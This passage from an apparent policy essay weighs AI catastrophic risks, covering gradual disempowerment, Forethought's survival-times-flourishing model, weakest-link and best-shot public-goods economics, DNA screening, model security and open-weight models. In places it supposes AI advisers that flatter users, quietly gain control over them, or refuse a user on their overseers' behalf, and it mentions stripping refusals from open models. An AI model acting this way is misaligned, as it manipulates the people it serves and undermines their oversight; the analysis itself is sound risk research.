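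The podcast host Rob Wiblin put the point about ownership to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud thought such protections were a great idea, but he doesn't think ownership guarantees control. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose control gradually. But the power passed to factory owners and parliaments, so they are better examples of one elite replacing another than of humans losing control.

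Defenders of the paper also questioned how much freedom leaders have even now. A chief executive or prime minister keeps the job largely by giving the company or the state what it needs. One defender imagined an AI adviser that tells its user only drastic government reform would preserve human influence, then declines to help because its overseers side with the government.

Much of the disagreement is about competition. Another defender imagined two rival groups, each with its own AI. One group tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and the other tells its AI to do the same while keeping people in charge. He predicted that the first group would win but its people would no longer run it. A critic replied that an aligned AI can compete just as hard while letting its owners decide how to use the winnings. Keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes about 1%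 of world output.

The answer depends on whether staying in charge sets people back once or every year. If two groups start with equal resources and one loses a fifth of its resources once to stay in charge, it still has 44% of the total. If it instead falls behind the other group by 5% every year, its share drops to 7% after fifty years. A one-off setback seems plausible if people only set the goals and let AI do the rest. A yearly setback seems more likely if they want to understand and approve each important decision, because a human committee takes hours or weeks to decide what AI could settle in seconds. People therefore give up the least when they only set the goals, but that is also when they rely most on the AI adviser.

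*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this reliance. An AI that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A developer who checks before launch that no single answer can do much harm could still miss this danger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill expected people to hand over more and more decisions as they came to trust their AI advisers, which would give great influence to the few companies that decide how the advisers use their discretion.

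People may also prefer not to hear warnings. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case for the view it criticises, using a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms that adapt their models. Customers buy AI that subtly flatters them, and they dismiss its critics as rivals for status. People who insist on the truth use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. In this scenario, an AI adviser could do exactly what its user wanted and still leave the user worse off.

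The objection is much stronger for a few powerful people than for everyone else. Someone with no job and no shares could get an accurate warning but be unable to act on it. The most likely bad outcome therefore seems to be that a few people hold power nobody can check, even though none of them seized it. This would be about as bad as the result of a coup.

### Harm without a single fatal failure

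Gradual disempowerment is an example of harm that builds up without a decisive event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* calls this accumulative risk, in which many small harms leave society unable to withstand a final shock.

David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis, from 2020, is that growing technological complexity could itself make civilisation fragile, even if no single invention is as dangerous as Bostrom's easily made bomb. For example, a hospital, a port and a bank that rely on the same AI provider may all save money on ordinary days and then fail together when the provider does.

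Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives an example of a "hot mess". Voters blame AI for job losses, and data centre construction slows. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers, which widens inequality. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic damage. The American government panics and keeps new models from the public, leaving the best AI to the laboratories and the security services. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

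No step before the war is fatal, and stopping any one of them might have prevented the war. In that respect the story resembles the steps of a terrorist attack more than a sum of separate losses. Barak argues more generally that many such sequences are possible. He compares them to the start of the First World War, when structural tensions had built up before a single event set off the fighting. On this account, inequality and distrust cause harm mainly by making the next shock more dangerous.

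Some of these harms may also slow AI down. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But in Barak's own example, the public backlash slows data centre construction. A society with failing institutions might also struggle to keep its chip factories and power stations running.

### Do the harms add up or reach a tipping point?

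A sudden collapse can still be additive from a funder's point of view. Suppose a society faces ten possible harms of equal size and collapses once it has suffered a critical number of them. If everyone knew that the number was six, preventing a harm would help only if it kept the total below six. But nobody knows the number, and if any number from one to ten is equally likely, each harm adds ten percentage points to the chance of collapse, however many others have occurred. If the critical number is probably five or six, the fifth and sixth harms matter much more than the tenth.

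Feedback between institutions works differently. If AI directly removes 10% of people's influence, and every point of lost influence causes another half point of loss through politics and culture, the losses run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and add up to 20%. In general, if each point causes a further k points, the total is

total loss = direct loss / (1 − k)

With k at 0.8 the total loss is 50%, and with k at 0.9 people lose all their influence. If k is 1 or more, even a tiny initial loss keeps growing until nothing is left. Losses that reinforce each other can therefore level off, whereas some accounts of gradual disempowerment suggest that they keep growing. Under this formula, governments can cut the total from 50% to 25% either by halving the direct loss or by lowering k from 0.8 to 0.6, perhaps by limiting how much companies can spend on politics.

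Nobody has measured k. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find the tipping points beyond which people's influence is critically weak. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to think k would rise over time. People lose some of the expertise and standing they need to contest the next decision each time a government bypasses them. Eventually they still have votes and formal authority but no real power. If this is right, people could reverse the early losses fairly easily but not the later ones.

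*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the slow pace gives people time to understand the problem and use AI to fix it, so they can leave much of the work until later. That is a good argument while k is well below 1, but waiting becomes dangerous if k rises before anyone notices. Researchers could look for early signs of a rise, such as by checking whether officials whose departments have automated their casework can still explain and overrule decisions.

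In the illustrative figures, gradual disempowerment happens in 10 futures out of 100. If people reverse it in five of these, losing a tenth of the value each time, and the other five lose nine tenths, the total loss equals the value of five futures. The futures where it isn't reversed keep a tenth of their value because well-aligned AI might run some things better than people do. Gradual disempowerment is therefore close to additive until people can no longer recover from it, when it becomes a weakest-link problem.

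### Surviving times flourishing

Moral error could ruin the future even if people stay in charge. To compare that loss with extinction, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) splits the expected value of the long-term future in two:

expected value ≈ S × F

S is the chance that humanity survives this century, and F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, counts humanity as failing to survive if something locks it into a future worth almost nothing. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill includes permanent rule by AI systems whose activities have no value, even if people remain alive.

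Unrecoverable misuse and total disempowerment therefore lower S. Most moral errors lower F, and a dictatorship could lower either, depending on the ruler. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value is 8%. Raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8 points, while raising S by one point adds 0.1. Forethought prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in each problem. Cutting the shortfall in F by 1% then does 36 times as much good as cutting the risk to survival by 1%.

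These ratios depend heavily on the estimates. Across the range of estimates Forethought finds reasonable, the figure of 36 could be as low as 1.9 or as high as 9,801. MacAskill once put F below 1% and now puts it at 5% to 10%. He accepts that the argument fails for people who think a catastrophe is very likely. If S were 10% and F were 80%, survival would be the larger problem by the same factor of 36.

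The two factors may also depend on each other. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a flourishing score of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a score of 1%. Preventing a catastrophe probably saves the badly run world, because 95% of catastrophes happen there. The future saved is worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best feasible one, about a fifth of the two worlds' average score of 10%.

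The multiplication in S × F follows from the definitions, since the expected value of a future that might not happen is its probability times its value if it does. We would still multiply S by F if F were itself a sum, so the multiplication doesn't show how moral choices combine.

### Is F a product of many moral choices?

Moral error would be a weakest-link problem if F were itself found by multiplying a society's scores on many moral choices, much like output in Kremer's O-ring model. The choices might include how to treat digital minds, how to treat animals, how many people to create, what a good life consists of, how to use resources beyond Earth, and how much freedom people have to live differently. If a society scores 0.9 on all six and the scores multiply, it achieves 0.53 of the possible value. If one score falls to 0.1, it achieves 0.06. If the scores were averaged instead, the same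 drop would lower the result only from 0.90 to 0.77.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives some support to the view that moral error could be fatal on its own. It argues that people would have to agree on most or all of the major moral issues to agree on what a mostly great future looks like. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would need to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. A mistake on any of these questions would affect everything built on the answer.

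The effects of some moral choices multiply. If a society uses half of the resources it could reach and gets half of the possible wellbeing from each unit, it achieves a quarter of what it could have. But the treatment of animals and the treatment of digital minds affect different beings, so those losses add. A single wrong choice can still be fatal if enough of the value depends on it. If digital minds account for 90% of the value at stake and animals for 1%, failing the digital minds loses nearly everything, however well the animals are treated.

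Multiplication also gives absurd results when a mistake makes the world worse than an empty one. Two choices that each score −0.5 have a product of +0.25, so two disasters look like a modest success. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse acknowledges that Forethought's series leaves out futures with negative value. He says this kept the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

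### Moral views on which value levels off

The calculations so far assume that using twice the resources equally well creates twice the value. On many moral views, value levels off instead. For example, it might equal r / (r + 0.0001), where r is the share of the reachable universe that a society uses well. A society that used 1% well would then achieve 99% of the possible value. If the society with one bad score out of six merely wasted 94% of its resources, it would still achieve more than 99%.

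People who think value levels off can also make room for others. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* suggests keeping humanity in a small part of the universe and giving the rest to beings created for their high welfare. This would almost perfectly satisfy both them and people who want as much welfare as possible. But two groups that each want to fill the universe with something different cannot both get most of what they want.

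In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill proposes saturationism, which combines features of both. If only total wellbeing matters, the best future may consist of endless copies of whichever digital mind produces the most happiness for the resources it uses. MacAskill thinks a world of varied and excellent lives would be better. On his view, an experience is worth less the more similar experiences already exist. He compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel under many small lamps, where lighting a dark part adds much more than turning up a lamp that is already bright.

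A simplified version has ten kinds of experience, and x units of wellbeing of one kind are worth x / (x + 1). A world that puts 90 units into a single kind achieves 0.99 out of a possible 10, while one that spreads them evenly achieves 9.

Saturationism puts a ceiling on value, but MacAskill thinks that getting close to it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Far below the ceiling, value rises almost in proportion to wellbeing, so wasting resources loses nearly as much value as it would if only total wellbeing mattered. Saturationism also adds another way to fail, since a society could make everyone blissful and still lose almost all potential value by making them all alike.

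It also limits how far good experiences can compensate for bad ones. In MacAskill's default version, the value of good experiences and the disvalue of bad ones level off separately, and the value of the world is the first minus the second. If the varied world also contained 9 units of suffering of each kind, its value would fall from 9 to zero. Doubling the wellbeing would raise it only to about 0.5, but removing the suffering would return it to 9. For a civilisation near the ceiling, large-scale suffering is therefore close to a weakest-link problem.

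The same formula implies that once a world contains enough suffering, more of the same kind hardly matters. MacAskill considers saturationism's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it, and he does not claim that people should accept the view outright.

### Could reflection and trade hit a narrow target?

Even if very few futures are mostly great, people might reach one by aiming at it. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, people might use AI to work out which futures are best and then choose one.

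Forethought doubts that most people would choose the same ideal. People agree on health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any aim. Once technology lets each group pursue its own ideal precisely, a life designed for pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy preferences. Past moral progress offers limited reassurance because it often depended on oppressed groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens cannot do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

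People might also learn what is right and not act on it. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Greater wealth alone therefore seems unlikely to make most people devote their resources to the common good. Researchers could partly test whether better advice would change people's aims by giving the same AI advisers to people with different moral views and seeing whether their views moved closer together.

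Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people want a comfortable utopia for humanity and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who care about digital minds could also give resources to an indifferent majority in exchange for treating those minds well, if doing so took few resources. The future could then go well even if only a small minority had the right values, so long as that minority controlled some resources.

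Trade works less well between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods. It also makes threats possible. For example, someone who does not care about suffering could threaten to create it unless others hand over resources. On moral views that give bad outcomes extra weight, even a few carried-out threats could cancel most of the good. Forethought thinks that if society could prevent these threats, trade would probably produce a mostly great future on views where value levels off as resources grow, but perhaps not on views where it keeps rising.

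### What trade needs from the other three risks

If people can trade, a society doesn't have to settle every moral question correctly in advance, which makes moral error less of a weakest-link problem. But people with the right values still have to exist, control some resources and be free to bargain. The other three risks threaten these conditions. An attack that kills everyone would end all trade, but a recoverable attack would do so only if an emergency government made permanent decisions about the future.

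Concentrating power reduces the range of views among those who hold it. If one person in a thousand has the right values and rulers are no more likely than anyone else to have them, a group of ten rulers has about a 1% chance of including such a person. A group of a thousand people with independent power has a 63% chance, and a group of ten thousand almost certainly includes one. Spreading power among more people isn't enough, though, because a majority could still ban things that only a minority values.

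Gradual disempowerment could prevent people from making the choice. Forethought warns that competition might determine the future even if nearly everyone held the same correct moral view. If most people relied on advisers from a few AI companies, those companies might narrow the range of views people considered. Any of these failures could also prevent later generations from correcting a moral error.

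The 40% figure for moral error therefore depends on both moral theory and the other risks. Someone who gives equal weight to a demanding view that makes moral error 70% likely and an easier one that makes it 10% likely arrives at 40%. But the chance of moral error might be 30% if power is spread out and people are still in charge, and 66% otherwise. That also averages to about 40% if power concentration and gradual disempowerment are independent. If misuse is independent as well, the chance of avoiding all four risks would be 48%, compared with 41% if moral error were independent of the rest. Reducing the chance of power concentration by one percentage point would then raise the chance of avoiding all four by 0.60 points instead of 0.51.

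## Finding out whose effort sets the level of protection

The chance of a catastrophic attack depends on dozens of DNA suppliers, every company that holds a dangerous model, and the governments that regulate them. A funder who wants to lower that chance needs to know whose extra effort would help. It might help no matter who makes it, only if the most careless actor makes it, or only if the best one does.

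Protection of this kind is a public good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules matter in practice. If three companies put in 5, 3 and 1 units of effort, they provide 9 units of protection under the sum rule, 1 under the minimum (weakest-link) rule and 5 under the maximum (best-shot) rule. These rules are three of the CES formulas that can also be used to combine risks, except that the sum may differ by a scale factor.

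Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link problem is a low-lying island called Anarchia (retold in Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt's 2013 paper *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*). Each landowner decides how strong a dike to build on his own land, and the sea floods the whole island if the weakest dike breaks. Best-shot problems are more like the search for a vaccine, where one success is enough for everybody.

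### Who contributes under each rule

The rule also affects how much people choose to contribute. In an example with three identical companies, the Xth unit of protection is worth 10 − X to each of them, so the second unit is worth 8 and the ninth is worth only 1. A company's own xth unit of effort costs it x, so each unit costs more than the last. Each company adds effort until one more unit would cost it more than it would gain, ignoring what the other two would gain.

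Under the sum rule, each company stops at 2.5 units, for a total of 7.5. Another unit would be worth 2.5 to each of the three, but the company that supplied it would bear the whole cost. The companies together would do best with a total of 9, but they fall short because each partly relies on the others, which economists call free riding.

Under the minimum rule, a company that cuts its effort also cuts its own protection, so it cannot free ride. It also gains nothing by doing more than the least active company. Any common level up to 5 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning no company wants to change its effort alone. The highest, 5 each, is also the best outcome for the group.

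Under the maximum rule, one company supplies 5 units and the other two supply nothing, because smaller efforts would add nothing. The group would do best if the active company supplied 7.5, but that company has no reason to supply more for the others' benefit.

| Rule | Effort in equilibrium | Protection | Best for the group | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.5 each | 7.5 | 9 | 83% |
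| Minimum | Up to 5 each | Up to 5 | 5 | Up to 100% |
| Maximum | 5 from one company | 5 | 7.5 | 67% |

Hirshleifer ranked free riding as mildest in weakest-link problems and worst in best-shot ones. He thought this ranking explained why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty.

Protection can still be weak when free riding is mild. Under the minimum rule, the three companies put in 15 units of effort in total and get 5 units of protection, whereas under the sum rule they put in 7.5 and get 7.5. Five units is also the most they can get in equilibrium under the minimum rule. If each company expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is an equilibrium too.

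### When protection costs some more than others

Differences between real companies change the results a good deal. Economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studies computer systems whose reliability depends on several people, each with a constant cost per unit of effort. If the three companies pay 2, 5 and 8 per unit, then acting alone they would stop at 8, 5 and 2 units of protection, respectively.

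Under the sum rule, the company with the lowest cost now provides all 8 units and the others free ride. Under the minimum rule, the company with the highest cost sets the level at 2, although the three together would do best at 5. So when costs differ, weakest-link problems also leave people with too little protection. Hirshleifer (1985), in a short correction to his original paper, similarly pointed out that the equilibrium is the level the less willing party would choose, which is below the efficient level.

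Under the maximum rule, a best-shot problem can end with the wrong actor doing the work, although Varian expects the company with the lowest cost to do it. If the lowest-cost company believes that the middle company will supply 5 units, it is better off taking those for free, which is worth 37.5 to it, than supplying 8 units itself, which would leave it with 32 after costs. The middle company would rather supply the 5 units than go without.

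Varian also shows that adding actors raises reliability under the sum rule and lowers it under the minimum rule, because a larger group is likely to include both a lower-cost actor and a higher-cost one. If each company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, four companies provide 8 units on average under the sum rule and 2 under the minimum rule. With 38 companies, the number of DNA providers in the MIT study that Amodei cites, the averages are 9.7 and 0.3.

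### What people do in experiments

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) found that when two people played and one moved first, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory's predictions under all three rules. When players chose at the same time, they only partly achieved the ideal outcome.

In a later experiment on free riding, *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002), 126 students played 14 rounds in pairs that changed every round. In the best-shot version, only the larger contribution counted and one player moved first. Theory predicts that the first player gives nothing and earns $1.14, while the second pays for everything and earns $0.35. In the last five rounds, 61% of pairs did exactly that. When contributions added up instead, most players shared the cost more evenly than theory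 predicts, and only 17% of pairs reached the predicted outcome if they moved in turn, and 1% if they moved together. Fairness seems to limit free riding only when a second person's contribution would add something.

Weakest-link problems go wrong in a different way, through mistrust. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) report the best-known experiment on this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, and Crawford (1991) describes it in detail in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

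Within ten rounds 72% of the students had fallen to the lowest effort, even though everyone wanted the same outcome and nobody could gain by cheating. When the experimenters made effort free, 96% chose the highest level by the fifth round, so the students evidently understood the game. When effort became costly again, most returned to the lowest level. But among students who stayed in the same pair throughout, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds.

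Group size matters because one doubtful person who chooses 1 is enough to make 7 the worse choice for everyone else. If 1 and 7 are the only likely choices, 7 is the better bet only when the chance that everyone else chooses it is above one half. If each of the others is 95% likely to choose 7, a student with one partner should choose 7. With fifteen others, the chance that all of them choose 7 is 46%, so 1 is the better choice.

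Someone could try to build trust by going first. In theory this works, because when people act in turn, Varian's weakest-link game has only one equilibrium, the highest level of effort that the least willing person will match. Cartwright and colleagues tested this with groups of four, a size at which cooperation usually collapses. In some groups the leader chose high effort and the others followed. In most groups effort stayed low, which they attribute more to the leaders than to the followers. An AI company that tightens its security before its rivals do should therefore expect some of them to follow, but it can't rely on this.

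### When nobody knows how much is enough

In those games the players knew what each level of effort would bring, but nobody knows how much DNA screening it would take to stop a competent attacker. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested the effect of such uncertainty on groups of ten. Each person had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and everyone lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to give 15 tokens. Under the sum rule, the group had to give 150 in total. Other groups knew only that the threshold would be between 10 and 20 tokens each, or between 100 and 200 in total. Before choosing, players could announce what they intended to give, but the announcements were not binding.

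| | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, with pledges | 90% | 15% |
| Weakest-link, without pledges | 30% | 2% |
| Sum, with pledges | 60% | 50% |
| Sum, without pledges | 30% | 37% |

The percentages are average chances of reaching the threshold. When the threshold was clear and players could talk, weakest-link groups did better than groups whose contributions were added together. When the threshold was unclear, weakest-link groups nearly always failed, even though their average contribution hardly changed. Five players in a hundred gave nothing, and nobody else could make up for them. Even when the threshold was only uncertain between 14 and 16 tokens, the success rate fell to 46%.

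There were only eight to ten groups of each kind, and the results for the sum rule conflict with earlier work. Carlsson and colleagues report that in a similar experiment from 2012, the success rate fell from 80% to 7% when the threshold became uncertain. So it isn't safe to conclude that additive problems withstand uncertainty. The fragility of weakest-link groups is easier to believe, because if 5% of people give nothing, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one of them.

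Laboratory groups may also be a poor guide to AI companies, which are few, deal with each other for years and can talk. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better when members can communicate, when they meet repeatedly, when effort reduces their earnings only slightly, or when a small group that has learned to cooperate takes in new members slowly. The few companies at the frontier meet several of these conditions, more than a worldwide market of DNA suppliers does.

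### Between the minimum and the sum

Most real problems lie between the extremes. Hirshleifer's correction includes a formula for these cases, which ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a lower weight than the one before. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, three companies that contribute 1, 3 and 5 units provide 3.75 units of protection. An extra unit from the least active company adds 1, while an extra unit from the most active adds only ¼.

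Arce and Sandler (2001) call these weaker-link goods in *Transnational public goods*. One of their examples is protection against computer viruses, where the most careless user does the most damage but everyone's precautions help a little. They also describe better-shot goods, where the largest effort counts most but smaller ones still have value. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed different polio vaccines, and the world benefited from having both.

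In a weaker-link problem, unlike a weakest-link one, one careless actor doesn't cancel everyone else's work, but actors can again gain by free riding. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. If both contribute 2, each has a net gain of 4, but either could raise its own net gain to 4.5 by cutting its contribution to 1. In the only stable outcomes, one country contributes 1 unit and gains 1, while the other contributes nothing and gains 3.

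### Sorting the safeguards

The same label can't be applied to a whole risk, because different safeguards against it follow different rules.

| Safeguard | Nearest rule | Whose effort matters most |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Weakest-link, or weaker-link if suppliers report suspicious orders | Suppliers that don't screen |
| Security of dangerous models | Weakest-link | The least secure developer that has one |
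| Discovering a safety method | Best-shot or better-shot | The strongest research groups |
| Adopting that method | Often weakest-link | The last developer to adopt it |
| Checks on power in the states with the best AI | Weakest-link | The state among them with the weakest checks |
| Good treatment of digital minds | Sum | Whoever runs the most of them |

How close DNA screening comes to being a strict weakest-link problem depends on what happens after a supplier refuses an order. If 36 of 38 suppliers screened their orders, the reverse of what the MIT study found, and refusals had no consequences, an attacker could keep ordering until he found one of the two that didn't screen. The other 36 would provide little protection. If every refusal led to a police visit, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 5% chance of getting through, and each additional supplier that started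 screening would lower that chance by 2.6 percentage points. Reporting refusals therefore makes partial screening useful, though it helps less against an attacker who already knows which two suppliers don't screen.

Attackers tend to concentrate their effort. Kovenock, in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, describes an experiment in which attackers needed to break only one link. When the larger force at a link always won it, attackers put everything into a single random link more than 80% of the time. A defender who cannot predict the target has to protect every link.

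Model security follows the minimum rule because a thief needs only one copy. If each developer has a 90% chance of preventing theft of its model, and the chances are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 73% with three developers and 28% with twelve. Only developers with dangerous models count in this calculation. A start-up with a weak model and poor security does no harm, but it counts once its model can teach someone to make a pathogen.

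Safety research is best-shot up to the point of discovery, but after that, protection depends on which developers adopt the result. One laboratory could discover a reliable test for hidden loyalties in AI systems and publish it for everyone, but the test gives no protection at a company that doesn't run it. Funders who treat safety research as purely best-shot may pay for the discovery and neglect the dull work of getting the last few developers to use it.

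Checks on power are harder to classify. Courts and parliaments mainly protect the people who live under them, which means much of their value adds up country by country. But for the risk of worldwide control, the weakest checks among the few states with a large lead in AI matter most, because a coup in any of those states could threaten everyone. Resistance from abroad is closer to additive, because rival states can pool their strength.

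The treatment of digital minds is an additive problem, because a company that treats its own systems well improves their lives whatever other companies do. The company that runs the most systems may matter more than the best-known company or the one that treats its systems worst.

### Why layers of defence behave differently

One working layer of defence is enough to stop an attack, so adding layers makes harm less likely, whereas adding separate risks makes it more likely. If three layers each fail 20% of the time, independently of one another, an attacker gets past all of them only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If three independent risks each have a 20% chance of happening, humanity has only a 51% chance of avoiding all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

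The 0.8% figure depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something disables all three together, perhaps because the same AI model runs them all and an attacker has found a way to bypass it. If each layer still fails 20% of the time overall, all three now fail together 5.4% of the time, nearly seven times as often. Adding a fourth layer that the same attack would disable lowers this only to 5.1%. Adding one that also fails 20% of the time, but independently of the others, lowers it to 1.1%. It is therefore better to add a different kind of protection, such as air filters, which don't rely on an AI model, before adding more layers of the same kind.

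Repeated attempts also weaken protection. If an attacker can try a hundred times and each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of success, there is a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. Layers that catch attackers are worth more than layers that only turn them away, because they limit the number of attempts. Layers can also discourage attackers by raising their costs. In Varian's model of a contest between one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if his costs are higher relative to what he stands to gain than the defender's are relative to what he stands to lose. Otherwise the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to work as hard as possible.

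If one of the three layers is DNA screening, a single supplier that refuses to take part raises a well-informed attacker's chance of success from 0.8% to 4%. The other layers still stop him 96% of the time. One supplier can therefore defeat a weakest-link layer while most of the protection remains, provided that the other layers don't also need everyone's cooperation. For example, a government can stockpile masks and build vaccine factories without the consent of any DNA supplier.

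### Matching the policy to the rule

Minimum standards suit weakest-link problems, and Varian's analysis of legal liability explains why making companies pay for damage may not be enough. Under the sum rule, a court can make the company with the lowest cost of prevention pay for everyone else's losses. The others then have no reason to take care, because they will be fully compensated, but this does no harm because the company with the lowest cost should be doing all the prevention anyway. Under the minimum rule, protection would fall to zero as soon as one company stopped trying. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, in which the court sets a level of due care and only companies that fall below it have to pay.

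A public standard also lets each company know what to expect from the others. Van Huyck's students failed because they couldn't trust one another to aim high, and Carlsson's groups did far better when they knew the target. But a legal standard makes only the legal target certain, not the level of protection needed to stop a real attacker. If regulators set the target below that level, companies may all settle on too little protection.

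A standard pairs naturally with help for those least able to meet it. In the example with costs of 2, 5 and 8, a standard of 5 units would leave the company with the highest cost worse off than if it closed, because it would pay 40 for protection worth 37.5 to it. At the old level of 2 units, it gained 2, and a payment of 4.5 would restore that gain. The other two companies together gain 18 when protection rises from 2 to 5, so they could make the payment and still be 13.5 better off. For DNA screening, the equivalent might be free screening software for small suppliers and a public laboratory that checks difficult orders.

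Companies know their own costs better than regulators do, and one that hopes for a subsidy has reason to exaggerate them. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when costs are private, even the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game is inefficient. Free tools are probably safer than cash, since a company gains little by pretending to need software it won't use.

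For best-shot problems, a single well-funded provider avoids both duplication and the risk that everyone waits for someone else to act. A government that wants a vaccine factory ready for the next pandemic can fully fund one instead of encouraging ten companies to each build part of one. The choice is less clear in research, because nobody knows in advance which attempt will work. If three independent teams each have a 30% chance of finding a safety method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. Funding one team is better only if the combined budget would raise that team's chance above 66%.

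### Laws that cover only large developers

Recent American state laws apply mainly to big companies. From January 2027, New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). An Illinois law will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

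A revenue threshold suits power concentration better than misuse. A faction that wants to seize power through exclusive access needs AI far better than anyone else's, which a small company is unlikely to have, whereas a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with an attack. As long as only rich companies can build such a model, a law that covers them covers every developer that matters, and thousands of harmless firms avoid the paperwork. This stops being true as training gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, a model that costs $500 million today would cost about $16 million in five years, and many companies below the threshold could afford one.

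A threshold based on what a model can do would follow the danger more closely than one based on revenue. Testing is expensive for a small company, which is another reason to help the least able. A public institute could run the tests for free, and regulators could leave alone any developer whose model falls below the threshold.

New York's requirements also differ from the standard of due care that Varian has in mind. A company that publishes its own framework tells its rivals what it intends to do, much as players in Carlsson's experiment did with their pledges. Pledges helped a great deal when players knew the target and much less when they didn't, and a law that lets each company write its own framework doesn't give them a common target. The fines are also small. The Paypers reports a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue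 and isn't tied to the harm a serious attack would do to everyone else. Independent audits, as in Illinois, should at least make it harder for companies to promise one thing and do another.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Users can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, or leave out the classifier that would have blocked the answers. The developer cannot watch what they do with it or take it back.

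Refusals, classifiers and monitoring by developers therefore come close to a strict weakest-link problem. Suppose ten companies have models able to guide someone through making a pathogen, and nine guard them perfectly. If the tenth publishes its model, an attacker can use that one and ignore the other nine. The nine companies' safeguards still prevent help that only their better models could give, so the value of those safeguards depends on how far ahead those models are of the best open model.

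State laws can do little about this by themselves. Even a perfect law in New York would not cover a foreign company that publishes its model abroad, and one release is enough. An international agreement could cover such companies, and the experiments suggest seeking one while few developers have the relevant ability. Groups of two or three usually cooperate in weakest-link games, and groups that start small sometimes keep cooperating as they grow. An agreement between three developers that later admits a fourth therefore has better prospects than one that begins with thirty.

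Once a model that anyone can download has a dangerous ability, persuading one more company to strengthen its refusals adds very little protection. A funder would do better to pay for defenses that still work when an attacker has good advice from a model, such as DNA screening with reports to the police, early detection of outbreaks and clean air in public buildings. Screening still depends on nearly every supplier taking part, but one determined government can provide early detection and clean air for its own population.

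## Checking whether a safeguard against one risk makes another worse

A law that lets only vetted organisations use the strongest AI models would hinder terrorists, but it would also leave fewer people able to check what those organisations do. The calculations so far leave out side effects like this because they change one risk and hold the other three fixed, whereas few real measures affect only one risk.

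The correction is simple in principle. With the illustrative figures and independent risks, a measure changes the chance of avoiding all four by roughly

0.43a + 0.51b + 0.46c + 0.68d

where a, b, c and d are the percentage points it takes off misuse, power concentration, gradual disempowerment and moral error. A rise in a risk counts as a negative number. A measure that takes three points off misuse seems to be worth 1.3 points, but if it also adds one point to moral error, half of that gain disappears.

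### Control versus distribution

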